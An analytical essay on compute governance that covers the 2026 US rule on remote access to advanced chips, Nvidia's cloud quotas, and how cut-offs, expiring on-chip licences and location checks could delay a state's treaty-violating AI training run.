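With remote access, a customer uses chips in another country over a network. The data centre's operator controls the customer's account and the power supply, so it can end access within minutes of deciding to. If the host country already has a law that lets it order this, the whole process could take a day or two.

Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power abroad. Megaspeed and similar firms used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than a third of the 2.8 million it attributes to China in total. Probably only part of that million is used for training, since the companies also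 need computing power to serve customers. The US government did not quantify the computing involved when it announced its new rule on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not restrict the rental of computing power over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As late as August, Stanciuc wrote in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (2026) that it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud computing at all, because its powers were designed for physical goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give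 it that authority.

### What the November 2026 rule does

BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule refers specifically to the use of American chips to train advanced models.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, though early reports conflicted on this. BIS had filed it for public inspection three days earlier, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) notes that an interim final rule binds exporters at once, without the usual wait for public comments.

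The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion.

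"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take about ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so the threshold covers any rented cluster that could matter in a breakout.

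The rule is much weaker against a run that has already started. Data centres that served such companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. Reports of a 90-day delay to the whole rule probably misread this deadline. The penalty is the loss of later chips, so it would do little to deter an operator that didn't expect to buy more.

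An earlier decision was just as cautious about chips already in place. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But data centres that might have received such chips without a licence could keep using and servicing them "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

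The political process was also slow. In early August, Stanciuc reported that BIS had begun to list the countries where Chinese companies were renting chips, and that the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules. The February deadline falls more than six months after that report. In its release, BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end.

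An operator could cut off a state's access in an afternoon, and the 2026 rule mainly shows that a government can take months over it. In a breakout, the United States could forbid operators to serve the violator at all, with immediate effect, and threaten them with sanctions. A treaty could oblige host countries to give the same order.

### Nvidia's limits on its cloud partners

Nvidia acted a week before the government did. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that the company's cloud partners faced a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota. A supplier can impose such terms without waiting for a new law, and cloud companies that want more Nvidia chips have a strong reason to accept them.

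A quota limits the Chinese share of a data centre rather than the amount of computing power. If Nvidia measures the share by capacity, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The government's limit of 760 chips is far stricter.

### What a cut-off would do to a run

Suppose a state plans a 60-day run on 150,000 H100-equivalents, with 100,000 at home and 50,000 rented abroad. On day 10, the host country disconnects the rented chips. The remaining work, which would have taken 50 days on all the chips, now takes 75 on those at home, so the run finishes on day 85, 25 days late. A chip embargo would cause a shorter delay in the same time. If all the chips were abroad, disconnecting them would stop the run.

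A state planning a breakout would know that its access to rented data centres abroad could be cut off, so it would move the training home first. It might not need new chips to do this, because it could train on the chips it has at home and serve its customers from the rented data centres. A cut-off would then disrupt ordinary services but not the training run. The government would probably tolerate a month or two of disruption if the forbidden model mattered enough.

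The move might give other states some warning. Cloud operators would notice if several large Chinese customers stopped training within a few weeks. But customers can also have innocent reasons to move. Under the 2026 rule, for example, Chinese companies now have to find other computing power or hope that their hosts obtain licences. Some of them will turn to the black market, where the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million, Downing reported.

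A ban on renting gives Chinese companies less computing power today, as intended, but it also encourages them to keep more of what they have at home. That is a drawback for a future treaty, because an order to disconnect chips can reach those in Malaysia but not those smuggled into China. If an agreement ever came into force, its members might prefer that a potential violator rent much of its computing power abroad, under monitoring, because they could then cut off its access.

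### How an expiring licence would work

An on-chip licence would extend this kind of control to chips in the violator's own data centres. Each chip would contain a secure component that checks for a valid licence, a short digital message that authorises that particular chip to run at full speed until a certain date. The licensing authority would sign the message with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature. If no new licence arrived by the expiry date, the chip would slow down or stop. In one version, called offline licensing, the owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip needs no connection to an outside network.

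Most sanctions require governments to act, but if chips need an expiring licence to work, governments can disable them by not renewing it. The chips keep working until the last licence runs out, so the length of the licence determines how much of a computing run a violator can still complete.

A violator might start a 60-day run on chips whose 30-day licences were all renewed that day. If other states discover the violation on day 10 and agree on day 20 to refuse renewal, the chips stop on day 30, halfway through the run. If they agree 11 days later, on day 31, the licences have already been renewed for another 30 days, and the run finishes on day 60.

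More generally, if a run takes R days and a licence lasts L days, other states have at least R − L days to detect the violation and refuse renewal. They have exactly that long if the run ends just as a licence expires, and may otherwise have a little longer. The second column of results below is for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Length of licence | Response window, 60-day run | Response window, 29-day run |
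|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 53 days | 22 days |
| 14 days | 46 days | 15 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | None |
| 90 days | None | None |

A monthly licence would not stop the shorter run, because a violator could complete it on a single licence. Weekly licences would leave three weeks to act, which is feasible if members have agreed on the procedure in advance.

The authority could also stagger the renewals so that one-thirtieth of the chips came due each day. After a refusal, the cluster would shrink steadily over 30 days and do only as much work as the full cluster would do in 15. The authority could then stop the 60-day run by refusing renewal at any time before day 45, rather than before day 30. Staggering costs almost nothing and gains as much time here as cutting the licence to 15 days.

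A late refusal would still have some value. If other states refused renewal on day 40 in the original example, the run would still finish on day 60, but the chips would stop working that same day. The violator would then have its model but no licensed chips to run it on, which an embargo on new chips could not achieve.

### Which chips a licence would reach

All of this assumes that every chip in the run needs a licence. Partial coverage would do little to delay the run unless it included nearly all of them. If only half of the 100,000 chips needed a licence, the other half would finish the remaining work in 60 days after day 30, and the run would end on day 90 instead of day 60. If nine-tenths needed one, the other 10,000 chips would take 300 days to finish the remaining work.

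Chips sold without the feature would not gain it later unless their owner accepted a change. As with unmonitored chips, the danger depends on their number rather than their share of the stock, so it would last until they wore out.

Licensing also doesn't cover chips that a state makes itself. About half of the computing power on Chinese territory comes from Chinese chips, so a licence on every American chip ever sold there would have covered at most the other half. It would have had no effect on Huawei's Horinger campus, which is big enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own.

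Licences would work better against a state that had no chip industry and began buying chips after the feature became standard. They would also help against smuggling, because the authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had disappeared from its registered site.

### Location checks and the power to disable

"Chip security" often refers to two different features. A location check shows roughly where a chip is, and an expiring licence can stop it from working. Location checks are much closer to general use.

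One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

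The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, mainly concerns the location of chips. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report chips found in the wrong place. The bill's only step towards a power to disable chips is a study of additional mechanisms, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The department would conduct the study and could later require those mechanisms.

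A location check could help prevent a covert breakout by making it harder to build up a hidden stock of chips. In an open breakout, everyone would already know that the violator's chips were in its data centres, and the check would only confirm this.

The ability to disable chips is less advanced. Many of the parts exist, since modern AI chips can already check signed software and prove their identity. But in August 2025 Nvidia stated that its chips had no kill switch and should not have one. A licence that could stop a breakout would also have to withstand months of attempts to bypass it by a government that owned the chips, had expelled the inspectors and employed good engineers. That is much harder than deterring a smuggler, and a design should be shown to do it before a treaty relies on it.

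### Software, updates and servicing

From the first day, suppliers could also stop providing software updates, technical support and repairs. This would affect any foreign chip whose owner relied on such help. However, a training run uses software that is already installed, and developers avoid changing it during the run if they can. Losing repairs would matter little, because few chips fail during a run of a few months.

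Over several years, a ban on support would matter more, because bugs and security holes would accumulate and engineers would have to adapt new kinds of model to old software without help.

### Objections to on-chip licences

Nvidia's main argument against a kill switch is that it would make every chip less secure. Whoever could disable a country's data centres would have enormous power over it, and criminals or hostile governments would try to get that power. Hospitals and banks increasingly depend on these chips. An expiring licence is somewhat safer than a switch, because a thief with the signing key could issue licences but could not cancel those already in place. The greater danger is an attack or fault that prevents the authority from issuing new licences. With a 30-day licence, the authority would have on average about two weeks to recover before a given chip stopped, and with a 7-day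 licence only three or four days. Short licences are therefore the riskiest in normal use, although they work best against a breakout.

If other states refused to renew the chips' licences because of a false alarm, the owners would lose days or weeks of work, but the chips could start again as soon as they received new licences. A mistaken attack on data centres placed within a rival's reach would destroy the chips.

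Buyers may refuse chips that have a built-in way to disable them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. A chip openly sold with such a feature would be harder to sell. Beijing has already held up imports of hundreds of thousands of H200s, which have no such feature. Supporters of licences can reply that foreign chips are better than domestic ones and that many buyers would accept conditions to get them. That seems true of most countries but doubtful for China, where the licences would matter most.

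An agreement that put the same licences on American chips would be easier for China to accept, but the two governments would have to decide who signs them. The licences could stop a breakout only if both governments had to sign, because otherwise a violator could renew its own. Requiring both signatures would avoid the usual problem with collective sanctions, in which one reluctant member blocks action, but it would also let each government shut down the other's data centres whenever it liked, perhaps in a dispute about something else. Each country would therefore have to trust its rival with its economy at every weekly renewal.

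The remaining objection is that licences would push buyers towards domestic chips, which nobody abroad could switch off. The shift would be gradual, because Chinese factories can't yet replace all the chips China imports, but China already has enough domestic chips for a forbidden run. An agreement would have to put licences on those chips too. Since China would design and make them, other members would need to inspect the designs and test factory samples before any breakout began.
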